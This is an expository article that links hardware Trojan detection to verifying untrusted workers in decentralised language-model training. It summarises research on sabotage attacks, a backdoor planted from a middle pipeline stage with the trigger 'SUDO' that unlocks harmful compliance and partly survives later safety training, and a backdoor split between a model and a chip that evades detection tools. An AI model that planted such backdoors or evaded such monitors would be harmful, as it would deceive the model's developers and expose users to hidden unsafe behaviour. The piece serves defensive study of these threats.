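# Hardware Trojan detection methods and the verification of untrusted parts of AI training runs

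## Chips and training runs built from parts made by others

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. Only someone involved in producing the chip can make such a change, but many people are involved. Most companies that design chips own no factory. They buy some of the circuit from outside vendors, design the rest with commercial software, and send the finished design to a manufacturer that may be on another continent. According to *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, a review of defences against malicious circuits, research on the problem began in earnest around 2005, after the US Defense Science Board had warned of potential counterfeit chips.

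Training large neural networks has begun to raise a similar problem. Groups without a data centre now train language models on strangers' machines, each of which computes one part of the run. A stranger can send back something other than the result of the assigned computation. In 2026 Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a participant who holds a single intermediate part of a model can plant a backdoor in the whole model, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. With both chips and training runs, someone has to decide whether to accept a component from a maker who may be dishonest, and on what evidence.

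### From specification to finished chip

A chip begins as a specification, a statement of what the circuit should do, how fast, and with how much power. Engineers turn the specification into register-transfer level (RTL) code, written in a hardware description language such as Verilog. RTL code describes how values move between storage elements on each tick of the clock, but doesn't specify individual logic gates. A synthesis program translates the code into a netlist, which lists the gates and the connections between them. The program takes the gates from a standard-cell library, a catalogue of small ready-made circuits such as an inverter or a one-bit memory. Other programs then place these cells on the chip's surface and route the wires, producing a geometric drawing called the layout. The foundry, the factory that makes the chip, creates masks from the layout and uses them to print the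 circuit onto silicon wafers, layer by layer, before the chips are tested and packaged.

Few design teams write all of a chip's code themselves. Most buy some ready-made circuit blocks, called IP cores, such as USB controllers, and a modern design can contain tens or hundreds of them. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes soft cores, delivered as RTL code; firm cores, delivered as a netlist; and hard cores, delivered as a finished layout. A buyer could in principle read a soft core line by line, but most purchased cores are hard cores or encrypted, and buyers use them as black boxes.

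Each hand-over gives someone an opportunity to insert a Trojan. An IP vendor, or one employee there, can build one into the core before the sale. A designer inside the company or a subverted synthesis program can add one to the code. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes how the supplier of the standard-cell library can act more subtly, by altering the inside of a cell while preserving its normal function and leaving the customer's code and netlist untouched. An attacker at the foundry can change the masks to add, delete or modify gates, without the cooperation of the whole factory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) also considers an interceptor who tampers with the layout file in transit, an intruder in the foundry's submission portal, and a lone employee with access to intermediate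 files.

Testing comes too late to insert most Trojans, but a dishonest tester can pass a chip that should fail. The foundry often runs the production tests. Jain, Zhou and Guin point out in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* that an attacker there can study the test patterns beforehand and design a Trojan that none of them activates. Even an honest tester normally looks for manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck at zero, using patterns that engineers derived from the Trojan-free netlist, so no pattern targets a circuit that the netlist does not contain.

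Researchers disagree about which stages of this chain to count as points where a Trojan could be inserted. The taxonomy of Shakya and colleagues includes every phase from specification to assembly and packaging. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, include only design, manufacturing, and the integration of bought blocks with in-house ones. On their threat scale from 0 to 10, a conspiracy of designer, integrator and manufacturer scores 10, one without the manufacturer scores 8, and one without the designer scores 6. They argue that a designer knows the circuit well enough to pick a very rare trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. The scores only rank the threats, and the reasoning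 behind them does not fit every attack. Dorschel and colleagues study an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another from the same library, which requires no extra hardware.

The IP vendor, the chip developer and the foundry may each be honest or dishonest, which gives seven combinations with at least one dishonest party. Shakya and colleagues treat each combination as a separate attack model. A buyer of off-the-shelf chips is in the worst position because they can't vouch for any of the three. According to Shakya and colleagues, a trustworthy design house usually deals with both an untrusted vendor and an untrusted foundry.

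### Trigger and payload

Most Trojans in the research literature have two parts. The trigger is the rare input or condition that activates the Trojan, and the payload is the harmful action that follows.

Suppose a chip encrypts 128-bit blocks with a secret key, and an attacker adds a comparator that checks each incoming block against one fixed value, along with a switch at the output. When the chosen block arrives, the switch outputs the key instead of the encrypted data. For any other block, the chip behaves as designed. The arrival of the chosen block is the trigger, and the leak of the key is the payload. There are 2¹²⁸ possible blocks, so a tester who fed in a billion random ones every second would wait about 10²² years, on average, for the right one.

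*Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* calls a trigger of this kind a single-shot cheat code. An attacker can also spread the code over a sequence of inputs, or use a counter that triggers the Trojan after a set number of clock ticks. In a chip that runs at one gigahertz, a 40-bit counter takes about 18 minutes, or about a trillion ticks, to reach its end, while a validation test before manufacture might cover ten million ticks. Engineers call a Trojan combinational if its trigger depends only on the signals present at one moment, and sequential if its trigger contains memory, as the counter does. Triggers can also be analogue. Jain and colleagues describe a design in which a capacitor gathers charge whenever a neighbouring wire switches, and the Trojan activates once the wire has switched often enough in a short time.

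Payloads also vary. The leaked key is an example of what the same review calls an emitter payload, which sends out information beyond the chip's specification. A corrupter payload changes data that other parts of the chip rely on. It takes more careful engineering, because the rest of the system may otherwise fail in ways that expose the attacker.

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (2010), sort Trojans by physical form, activation and action. They divide physical form into functional Trojans, for which the attacker adds or removes transistors or gates, and parametric ones, for which the attacker only alters existing wires and transistors. Some Trojans have no trigger, such as a parametric Trojan made by thinning a wire so that it wears out early, which is active from the first day. The classification also covers size and placement. The added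 gates may be clustered or scattered across the chip, and an attacker who has to redraw the layout to fit them changes the chip's delays and power use, which makes the Trojan easier to detect. Shakya and colleagues add the level of description at which the attacker works and the part of the chip affected, such as the processor, memory or clock. A detection method suited to one class can miss another altogether. For example, a test that compares outputs might catch the key-leaking circuit, but it will not find a thin wire that still carries its signal.

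### One training step, and two ways to divide it

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines its input with a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, and passes the result to the next layer. Training repeats one step many thousands of times, and each step adjusts the weights slightly to improve the network's predictions.

Suppose a language model's 32 layers are divided into four stages of eight, where stage i computes a function fᵢ with weights θᵢ. In the forward pass, stage 1 takes a batch of text x and computes h₁ = f₁(x; θ₁). Stage 2 computes h₂ = f₂(h₁; θ₂), and so on to h₄, the model's predictions of each next word. The numbers passed between stages, h₁ to h₃, are called activations. A formula then compares the predictions with the actual text to give the loss L, a single number that is large when the predictions are poor.

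The backward pass runs the other way. Stage 4 works out how L would respond to a small change in its own weights, and also how L would respond to a small change in its input h₃. It sends the second result, g₃ = ∂L/∂h₃, back to stage 3. By the chain rule of calculus, stage 3 can now compute both the gradient for its weights and the signal for its predecessor:

∂L/∂θ₃ = (∂h₃/∂θ₃)ᵀ g₃  and  g₂ = (∂h₃/∂h₂)ᵀ g₃.

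Once the signal reaches stage 1, every stage has a gradient for its weights and updates them by θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. (Practical optimisers also use earlier gradients.) Stage 3 receives neither the text nor the loss, but its activations affect the loss, and its backward signal determines how stages 1 and 2 change.

Data parallelism and pipeline parallelism are the two main ways to divide this work among workers that are far apart. A worker is a machine, or the party that runs it, and a shard is the part of the run that a worker computes.

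Under data parallelism, four workers would each hold a complete copy of the model, all 32 layers. Each computes a gradient Gᵢ on its own quarter of the batch. The workers then exchange gradients and apply the same average, (G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + G₄)/4, so that their copies stay identical. They can do this at every step inside a data centre, but home internet connections are too slow. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take 5,000 years. Workers on the internet therefore take many steps alone, up to 500 in one method, and average only the accumulated changes. The field calls such runs *trustless* when anyone may join. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a trustless run in which the peers trained a model with 72 billion weights by exchanging heavily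 compressed versions of their accumulated changes.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into consecutive stages and gives each worker one stage. With four workers, for example, worker 1 might hold layers 1 to 8, worker 2 layers 9 to 16, and so on. The workers send activations and gradients to each other over the network. If they processed only one batch at a time without dividing it, three of the four would be idle at any moment. They therefore split the batch into microbatches, so that worker 1 can start on the second while worker 2 processes the first. No worker needs enough memory for the whole model, so a home graphics card can help train a model much too large to fit on it.

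Data-parallel and pipeline training expose the run in different places. A data-parallel worker contributes one of several updates to an average, while a pipeline worker's output goes straight into the next worker's computation. Existing frameworks such as SWARM don't check that output on the way, as Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) note in *Sentinel*.

Large runs usually combine several ways of dividing the work. Meta used four at once to train its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 processors, including tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside a single layer. Expert parallelism is another option for models that contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a model over the internet using only data and pipeline parallelism. They split the model, which had 8.6 billion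 weights, into seven stages and had many workers hold copies of each stage. Small coordinating programs carried every microbatch from stage to stage and picked one worker at each. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards, joining and leaving whenever their owners chose.

### Why train on other people's machines

The main reason to train a model across many participants' computers is cost. Training a large model usually requires thousands of identical processors with very fast links between them, and anyone without such a cluster has to rent or build one. A good deal of computing power exists elsewhere. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI processors in late 2025 at the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, of which the largest single data centre held less than 2%, and thought a significant fraction of the total might sit idle for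 long periods. Avraham and colleagues are also concerned with ownership. No participant in their system ever holds all the weights, so none can take the model, and they hope its value will stay with the people who contributed to it.

The largest developers have little reason to join internet-based training runs, because they can afford more efficient data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the largest such runs up to the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the leading models, although their scale was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. For now, dishonest workers are therefore mainly a concern for smaller companies and volunteer networks. A company that rents a conventional cluster also trains on machines it does not own, but a single provider is responsible for all of them under contract.

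Organisers know more about the workers in some training runs than in others. Earlier internet runs relied largely on contributors whom the organisers had approved in advance, whereas *Covenant-72B* let peers join and leave freely. Agora falls between the two, since anyone may apply but a gatekeeper program verifies the newcomer's software package before admitting the machine.

### Untrusted execution and untrusted specification

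In 2013 Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues, in *Hardware Security*, reduced the Trojan threat to two scenarios. The attacker either works in the foundry or designs the circuit, whether at an IP vendor or inside the company. Tehranipoor's lecture slides, *Hardware Trojan*, use the term "IC trust" (IC stands for integrated circuit) when the foundry is the suspect and "IP trust" when the vendor is. The two cases differ in whether the defender has anything reliable to compare the component with.

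When a company sends a foundry a layout it trusts, it only needs to check that the foundry followed it. The layout fixes the position of every transistor and wire. Chips made from the same layout still differ slightly, because some physical variation, called process variation, is unavoidable. If a chip departs from the layout by more than this, it is wrong, and nobody needs to work out what the departure does. Finding such a departure among billions of transistors may still be very hard.

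The buyer of an IP core has no such reference, because the code or netlist that would serve as one comes from the supplier under suspicion. Tehranipoor writes that the buyer must establish that the core does what its specification demands, "nothing less, nothing more", and could use the written specification as the trusted reference. This helps considerably in checking that the core does everything required. If it implements a public encryption standard, for example, anyone can check its outputs against the standard. The specification is much less help in ruling out additional behaviour. The key-leaking circuit described above departs from the standard on one block in 2¹²⁸, and a Trojan that leaked the key through fluctuations in power use would not depart from it at all.

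Solving the first problem is worth little until the second is solved. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* argues that designers have no basis for securing the foundry without a "golden design" to send to it. Work on foundries tends to assume such a design. Dorschel and colleagues do so explicitly, and exclude malicious IP blocks and subverted design tools from their study. A perfect match between chip and layout therefore shows that the foundry did not alter the design, but it would not reveal a vendor's Trojan, which would be present in both.

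Training has counterparts to both cases. A pipeline worker receives exact instructions that specify the starting weights, activations, learning rate and optimiser. These determine the correct output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The organiser wrote the instructions and has no reason to doubt them, but doubts whether the worker followed them, just as a chip company doubts whether its foundry followed the design.

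A developer who uses parts that somebody else has trained is in the same position as the IP buyer. These parts may be layers, experts, or adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that adapt an existing model to a new task. The developer receives a file of numbers, perhaps with a description and some test scores, but has no correct version to compare it with, since a great many different sets of weights would match the same description. If the supplier also hands over the training data and a full record of the steps, the developer can check that the training was carried out as recorded. But the supplier still chose the data, which may contain the backdoor.

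Some cases fall into both categories. A foundry may also supply the standard-cell library, and a corrupt library corrupts a layout that the designer trusts. Similarly, a data-parallel worker may train on its own data. The organiser prescribes the procedure, but the worker chooses the input, so the worker can follow the procedure correctly and still produce a poisoned update if the text is poisoned.

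Even when only the execution is in doubt, the defender has to trust someone. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that honest workers hold the first and last layers, which handle users' data and compute the loss. They also place verifiers, which are trusted machines that check what the workers send, between the stages. Chip researchers make comparable assumptions, which the table lists for four methods they developed mainly for cases where the foundry is untrusted.

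| Method | What the defender observes | What the defender has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Side-channel fingerprinting | Power use, signal delays or electromagnetic emission while the chip runs | A reference fingerprint, usually from chips known to be clean |
| Logic testing | The chip's outputs for chosen inputs | The list of correct outputs, and whoever applies the tests |
| Golden models | Differences between the suspect chip and a reference | The reference, which may be a chip, a layout, a simulation or a specification |
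| Split manufacturing | Nothing about the finished chip; one foundry makes the transistors and never sees the upper wiring | The design, and the second foundry, which adds that wiring |

The rows overlap. Shakya and colleagues observe that most, if not all, side-channel techniques need a golden model, so the first method often depends on the third. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe the practice of obtaining one by taking a few chips apart to confirm that they are clean. This is expensive and offers no guarantee for the remaining chips, because an attacker may have altered only part of the production run. Jain and colleagues class split manufacturing as prevention rather than detection, since it restricts what the attacker knows and leaves the finished chip unexamined.

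The table is less useful to buyers of IP cores. Rostami and colleagues remarked that most detection techniques target Trojans from the foundry, and the survey by Jain and colleagues doesn't cover Trojans from IP vendors. Buyers who have the core's code can search it for conditions that almost never occur. Buyers can also agree with the vendor on a set of security properties and then verify that the core has them.

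## What one malicious participant can do to a training run

A malicious worker can try to ruin the model or hide something in it. Sabotage, which researchers call an untargeted attack, makes the whole model worse. The loss rises, so the organiser can see that something is wrong without knowing who is responsible. A backdoor attack is targeted, and it succeeds only if the model still works well enough for people to use it. A successful backdoor barely changes the loss, because organisers measure the loss on ordinary text, which doesn't contain the backdoor's trigger.

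### Sabotage

Researchers studied dishonest workers in data-parallel training for years before anyone looked closely at pipelines. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of the pipeline threat in *Position*. They had circulated this account a year earlier as *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*. They assume that any stage except the first and last may be malicious, and that the attacker knows most details of the training setup.

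The usual defence in data-parallel training is to compare the workers' gradients and discard the outliers. Lu and colleagues point out that a pipeline with one worker per stage produces no second output to compare against. For example, only stage 3 produces the activations h₃, so the worker at stage 4 cannot check whether they are correct. Activations also vary more with the text than gradients do, so even an average over several workers is a poor estimate of the correct values.

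Lu and colleagues tried two simple attacks, with one malicious stage at a time. In the forward attack, the malicious stage reverses the sign of its activations before passing them on. In the backward attack, it sends random noise in place of the gradient. The researchers split existing language models across six machines and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on new text. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 30 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 30 equally likely words.

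When the attacker interfered in 70% of the training steps, perplexity rose in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and attack, by a factor of 1.8 to 87. A model with 350 million weights went from 41 to about 3,580 on web text, which made it useless. The results for attacks in 30% of the steps are much less clear, because seven of the twelve attacked models scored better than the unattacked ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked models had overfitted, meaning they had trained so long that they memorised their data and did worse on new text. If so, they are a poor baseline, and the experiment can't show how much damage occasional attacks do.

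Dolatabadi and colleagues tested more kinds of attack, on a model with 0.6 billion weights. They trained it from scratch on 128 workers, arranged in 16 stages of eight. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, though only a quarter of the attackers were active at any one time. A lone malicious worker would presumably do less damage than this scattered minority. Without an attack, the model reached a validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) of 3.82. The table gives the loss when attackers were present and nobody checked their output.

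| What the malicious workers sent | Loss with false activations | Loss with false gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.76 | 3.94 |
| Ones | 7.78 | 10.63 |
| Random numbers | 7.78 | 9.60 |
| Correct values with every sign reversed | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| Correct values with 1% of signs reversed | 4.67 | 3.98 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 10.16 |
| Correct values plus random noise | 3.89 | 10.81 |
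| Noise shaped to resemble the correct values | 7.68 | 4.18 |

The workers who sent zeros undid the training completely. The resulting loss of 11.76 is almost exactly what a model would score if it gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 words and word fragments in the vocabulary of Llama 3, the model family used here. Noise in the activations had the smallest effect, raising the loss by only 0.07. This increase is probably real, since repeated runs of two other attacks, with a detector switched on, had a standard deviation below 0.01. But an organiser who trains a model once has no clean run for comparison, and could easily blame a loss of 3.89 on poor settings.

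Dolatabadi and colleagues give two reasons why false activations can do more harm than false gradients. Activations are much larger numbers, which leaves more room for tampering. A false activation also affects every later stage in the forward pass and all stages in the backward pass, whereas a false gradient affects only the stages before it. The result for zeros fits this explanation, but false gradients did more damage in four of the eight rows. For ones and random numbers, this is probably because true gradients are so small that false values of ordinary size far outweigh them.

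Some of these values could come from a worker who doesn't intend to harm the model. Zeros and old results take almost no computation to produce, so a worker who wants to be paid without doing the work might send them. Machines also fail, and Lu and colleagues mention that hardware failures forced Meta to restart training its OPT model more than a hundred times. An organiser who finds a wrong value has to decide whether to expel the worker or just repeat the step.

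### Why honest workers can look guilty

The organiser also has to identify the malicious worker. Suppose a worker in stage 2 adds a small error to its activations. The honest worker in stage 3 applies its layers correctly, but its input is wrong, so its output is wrong too. Neural network layers are non-linear and can amplify the error. If the error measures 0.5 after stage 2, 0.8 after stage 3 and 1.3 after stage 4, a monitor with an alarm threshold of 1 will flag the honest worker in stage 4 instead of the attacker in stage 2.

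Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect. It also occurs in the backward pass, where a false gradient from stage 3 corrupts the gradients that stages 2 and 1 compute from it. Data-parallel workers don't compute their gradients from one another's output, so they avoid this problem. A monitor in a pipeline can't evaluate a worker's output until it has determined whether the worker's input was already corrupt.

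Repeating the computation doesn't entirely settle who is to blame either. Lu and colleagues propose that each stage redo its predecessor's work. If stage 4 then reports a mismatch, stage 3 may have sent a false result, or stage 4 may be lying. Stage 4 also needs stage 2's output to do the check, so stage 2 may have caused the mismatch by sending correct values to stage 3 and different ones to stage 4. Lu and colleagues had to route all values through a trusted central server to reduce the suspects from three to two.

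### A backdoor from the middle of the pipeline

Lu and colleagues expected that targeted attacks would also work on pipelines, but tested only sabotage. Ersoy and colleagues carried out the first backdoor attack. They took Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. Four workers held four layers each, and the second worker was malicious. It saw no prompts or answers in readable form and could change only its own layers. The attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests if the prompt ended in the word "SUDO", and otherwise behave normally.

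After training, the researchers gave the model harmful requests it had not seen before, and used a second model, Llama Guard 3, to classify each response as safe or unsafe. About 80% of the responses were safe without the trigger word, and 6% with it. A model fine-tuned on the same data with no attacker produced about as many unsafe responses as the attacked model did without the trigger, so the attack doesn't account for those. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning itself had weakened the model's earlier safety training.

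The validation loss on the finance data was nearly the same with and without the attack, so an organiser who watched only the loss would not have noticed the attack. Ersoy and colleagues then gave the finished model another round of safety training, as a cautious organiser might. This training did not include the trigger word, which an organiser would have no way of knowing, and the backdoor still worked on about 60% of the harmful requests. A cruder version of the attack caused a visible jump in the validation loss, and the safety training erased it.

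A worker who never sees the text can make the model react to one word, because each stage receives activations computed from the entire prompt. Information about the trigger word therefore reaches stage 2 even though the word itself does not. Everything the later stages compute depends on stage 2's output.

The attacker needs to know in advance which layers it will hold and what the model's weights are before fine-tuning. The weights are hard to keep secret. Ersoy and colleagues argue that the owner of a proprietary model would have to either reveal them to the workers or encrypt the computation, which still takes far too much computing power for training. An attacker who doesn't know which stage it will hold could prepare for every possible one, with extra work. When a group trains a model from scratch, the attacker has no finished model to prepare with.

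The attacker in the experiment also had the only copy of its stage. In a system such as Agora, averaging with the other workers at the same stage might dilute one worker's changes. Ersoy and colleagues did not test this, nor did they test the attack against a detector. According to *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from Gensyn, where both lead authors work, verification methods that learn what normal training looks like may provide no security at all. This may be true, but nobody has shown it for the detector built by Dolatabadi and colleagues, whose study left out backdoors.

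A single participant can also plant a backdoor when the participants exchange something other than activations. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers organisations that fine-tune adapters on private data and swap them with their neighbours every round. When one organisation poisoned its adapter, its neighbours' models began to refuse prompts containing a secret trigger, although the neighbours had never trained on a poisoned example. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on average 48 to 63% of the time. In some forms of reinforcement learning, participants share only text written by their models, and each model learns from the responses that score well. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief* reports that an attacker can poison this training by supplying high-scoring responses with malicious content.

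### A backdoor split between a model and its chip

All these backdoors are in the weights, so an inspector with the complete model would at least have the whole backdoor to examine. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by splitting a backdoor between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. The attack changes at most three of the model's neurons (single computing units) so that they respond unusually strongly when a small square appears in the picture. On its own, the model still classifies the picture correctly. A hardware Trojan in the chip monitors these neurons and, when they all respond strongly, raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

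Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on four standard image datasets. The model assigned at most 0.6% of the pictures with the square to the attacker's class on an unaltered chip, and between 93 and 100% on a chip with the Trojan. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than three percentage points.

Two programs that scan models for backdoors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, did not flag the altered model in any test. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that changes the model's answer, and in this model no such pattern exists until the chip is added. But both programs also missed a conventional backdoor that Amgain and colleagues included for comparison, so their failure is weak evidence that splitting the backdoor helped. Two other methods, which detect suspicious inputs by examining how the network processes them, give better evidence. They distinguished pictures with the conventional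 trigger from clean ones almost perfectly on most of the models, but did no better than chance on the split backdoor.

There is less evidence for the hardware half. The Trojan added at most 0.1% to the chip's area. It added at most 0.05% to the power use of the two larger chip designs, but up to 3.4% to that of the smallest. Amgain and colleagues argue that process variation would hide the circuit from side-channel measurements, and that testers would be very unlikely to activate it by chance. But they ran no hardware detection tests, and they produced only a gate-level design of the circuit, not a physical chip.

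HAMLOCK attacks a finished model rather than a training run, but it shows that a buyer can check two parts separately, find nothing malicious in either, and still end up with a malicious system. The same problem arises in a pipeline. An inspector who receives only the weights of stage 2 can't test them with a prompt, because that stage takes activations as input. Harmful responses appear only when all the stages are combined.

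This applies to checks that look for signs of malice in each part, but not to comparing each part with a trusted reference. If every stage's output matches what the organiser's instructions require, the complete run is the one the organiser ordered. Someone who had trained their own model could likewise find the neurons that HAMLOCK alters by comparing the weights on the chip with the originals. But Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to read the weights back from a finished device, and a customer who downloaded the altered model has no originals to compare them with.

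Testing the assembled system can also miss the attack, because the system misclassifies inputs only when the trigger is present. Amgain and colleagues tried two tests that observe only inputs and outputs, and on the complete system both mostly did little better than guessing. They call for new methods that verify hardware and software together.

### Small models and few repetitions

These experiments used small models. Lu and colleagues attacked language models with at most 7 billion weights, and the backdoored model had about 1 billion, while *Covenant-72B* has 72 billion. The number of workers sharing the model may matter more than its size. The attacker in the backdoor experiment held a quarter of the layers, but would hold only a sixteenth in a pipeline of 16 equal stages. Ersoy and colleagues don't report how the success rate changes with the attacker's share, or whether a later stage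 would have worked as well as the second.

Researchers also rarely repeated their experiments. Dolatabadi and colleagues give error bars for only two attacks, because of the cost of the runs. The backdoor results come from one model and one dataset, and the headline figures are for the best of several attack settings tried. Amgain and colleagues averaged their results over five runs, but on image classifiers, which are much simpler than language models.

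The triggers were simple too. The pipeline experiment used one fixed word, and HAMLOCK used small squares in fixed positions. An attacker might prefer a topic, a date or a combination of ordinary words, which a tester would find harder to guess. Such a trigger might also be harder to plant from a single stage, and Ersoy and colleagues did not try one.

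## Side-channel fingerprinting and statistical monitoring of workers

Side-channel methods may detect a hardware Trojan even when the tester can't guess its trigger, because they look for its physical effects on the chip. A dormant Trojan leaves the chip's outputs correct, but its transistors draw some current and its connections slow the signals they tap. The nearest equivalent in training is a monitor that flags unusual activations and gradients sent by workers. In both cases, the defender first needs a statistical baseline for normal behaviour.

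### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues set out the basic procedure in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). A tester takes a few chips from a batch, runs the same inputs on each, and records a side channel such as power use or electromagnetic emission. The tester then takes these chips apart and compares X-ray scans of each layer with the original masks. If the chips are clean, their recordings provide a statistical profile of how much clean chips differ from one another, called the fingerprint. The tester then runs the same inputs on the remaining chips, without taking them apart, and rejects those whose recordings don't fit the profile.

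A recording, or trace, from chip i is a sum of several parts:

rᵢ(t) = p(t) + vᵢ(t) + n(t) + τ(t)

Here p is the power the design should use at time t, vᵢ is the effect of process variation on this particular chip, n is measurement noise, and τ is the Trojan's contribution, which is zero for a clean chip. The noise changes with every repetition, so the tester can average it away. Averaging doesn't remove the process variation, but this variation tends to follow a few patterns, since a chip that draws too much power at one moment usually does so at related moments too. Agrawal and colleagues extracted these patterns from the clean chips using the Karhunen-Loève expansion, then examined the part of each trace that the patterns don't explain. Clean chips hardly differ in this part, so a weak Trojan signal can stand out.

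Tests of the method used AES and RSA encryption circuits, with Trojans built from counters and comparators. The University of New Mexico lecture slides *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017) list Trojan sizes from 10% down to 0.01% of the circuit and process variation of ±2, 5 or 7.5%. The method found Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit.

Agrawal and colleagues ran these tests in simulation. They modeled process variation by randomly altering the cell library, and real chips may vary in ways this model leaves out. They also warned that finding smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require designing chips differently. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a Trojan that took up 0.01% of it would contain 8 million, far more than the key-leaking circuit described earlier would need.

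Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), argued that total power use is too coarse a measure for a large circuit, and instead measured how long signals take to travel through it. A Trojan that is tiny compared with the whole chip can still add a noticeable delay to one path. They applied 163 test patterns to a circuit that implemented DES, an older encryption standard, and recorded the delay at each of 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they reduced the data to three dimensions and drew the smallest convex shape around the points for 990 clean chips. A chip passed only if its point lay in or near the shape for all 64 outputs.

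These chips were simulated too, with delays that varied by up to 7.5%. The method caught every chip that contained one of the comparator Trojans, which took up only 0.13% of the circuit. It was less successful with a counter Trojan about six times as large. The comparators added a gate to a signal's path, whereas the counter only tapped a signal, which slowed it slightly. Jin and Makris concluded that their method needed more work for Trojans that only tap a signal. The method also requires a way to measure path delays at high resolution, according to the UNM slides.

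### Why more measurements do not remove process variation

Suppose a Trojan adds 0.1% to a chip's power use, measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10%, and clean chips differ from each other with a standard deviation of 5%. Averaging N traces from one chip reduces the noise to 10%/√N, so a million traces would reduce it to 0.01%, a tenth of the Trojan's effect.

The tester now knows this chip's power use very precisely, but still can't tell whether it contains a Trojan. If the chip uses 1.1% more power than the average, a Trojan may account for 0.1 percentage points of that, or for none of it. The Trojan shifts the chip's power use by only a fiftieth of the standard deviation among clean chips. Even a billion traces wouldn't change this ratio, because they would all come from the same chip, with the same manufacturing variation.

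Averaging over M chips does reduce process variation, to 5%/√M if the chips vary independently. For the 0.1% effect to reach three standard deviations, the tester would need (3 × 5/0.1)² = 22,500 chips and a reliable figure for clean ones. The UNM slides describe a similar method for path delays that uses a simulation of the design as its reference. But averaging depends on the Trojan being in all or most of the chips. If a foundry altered only one chip in a hundred, the average would shift by 0.001%.

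A better statistical model doesn't remove the difficulty either. Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026), in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, trained a neural network to predict the next value in a clean circuit's power trace, so that large prediction errors suggest a Trojan. They used recordings from two boards with FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture. To find the smallest change the network could detect, they added random noise to clean traces. Detection was reliable when the noise reached 3% of peak power but deteriorated below that. A real Trojan doesn't behave like random noise, so 3% is only a rough guide, but it is 30 times the effect in the example. The method also needs clean traces for training and labelled traces from infected circuits to set the threshold.

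### Comparing one part of a chip with another

Fingerprinting works best when it uses measurements that process variation affects in the same way. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing* (2010), therefore compared regions of the same chip. They chose inputs that activate one region at a time, measured the current Iᵢ that each region draws, and computed for every pair of regions

Sᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ − Iⱼ)/Iᵢ.

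Suppose the adder on a typical chip draws 100 milliamps and the subtractor draws 80. Then S, the difference divided by the adder's current, is 0.20. On a chip that draws 5% more current everywhere, they draw 105 and 84, and S is still 0.20. If a Trojan in the subtractor adds half a milliamp, S falls to about 0.195 on either chip. A tester who measured only the subtractor's current could not have detected the Trojan, because that current already differs by 4 milliamps between the two chips.

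The calculation removes variation that affects the whole chip. Random differences between individual transistors mostly cancel if enough of them switch at once, and in the simulations 50 gates were enough. Gradual variation across the chip's surface cancels only partly, though neighbouring regions share most of it.

Du and colleagues simulated 500 clean and 500 infected copies of two circuits, an arithmetic unit and a digital filter. The Trojans took up less than 0.01% of the area. The method detected 94.1% of the infected arithmetic units and 93.4% of the infected filters, and wrongly flagged 0.9% and 2.3% of the clean ones. In a batch of 10,000 arithmetic units, 100 of them infected, a tester would find 94 infected chips and reject 89 clean ones. That may be acceptable, because destructively inspecting 183 chips is far easier than inspecting 10,000.

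They then measured ten physical FPGAs configured as a small processor, two of which contained a Trojan that occupied 0.08% of the area. The method identified both and located the Trojan in the correct region. However, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, because the two clean FPGAs in the test were among the eight clean ones used to set the threshold.

In *Self-Referencing*, Du and colleagues also still needed known-clean chips or extensive simulations to decide how large a change in S should count as suspicious, although *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) lists not needing clean chips as a major advantage of the approach. Detection also depends on the inputs. In one simulation, two pairs of inputs activated the subtractor, but only one pair made the Trojan in it visible.

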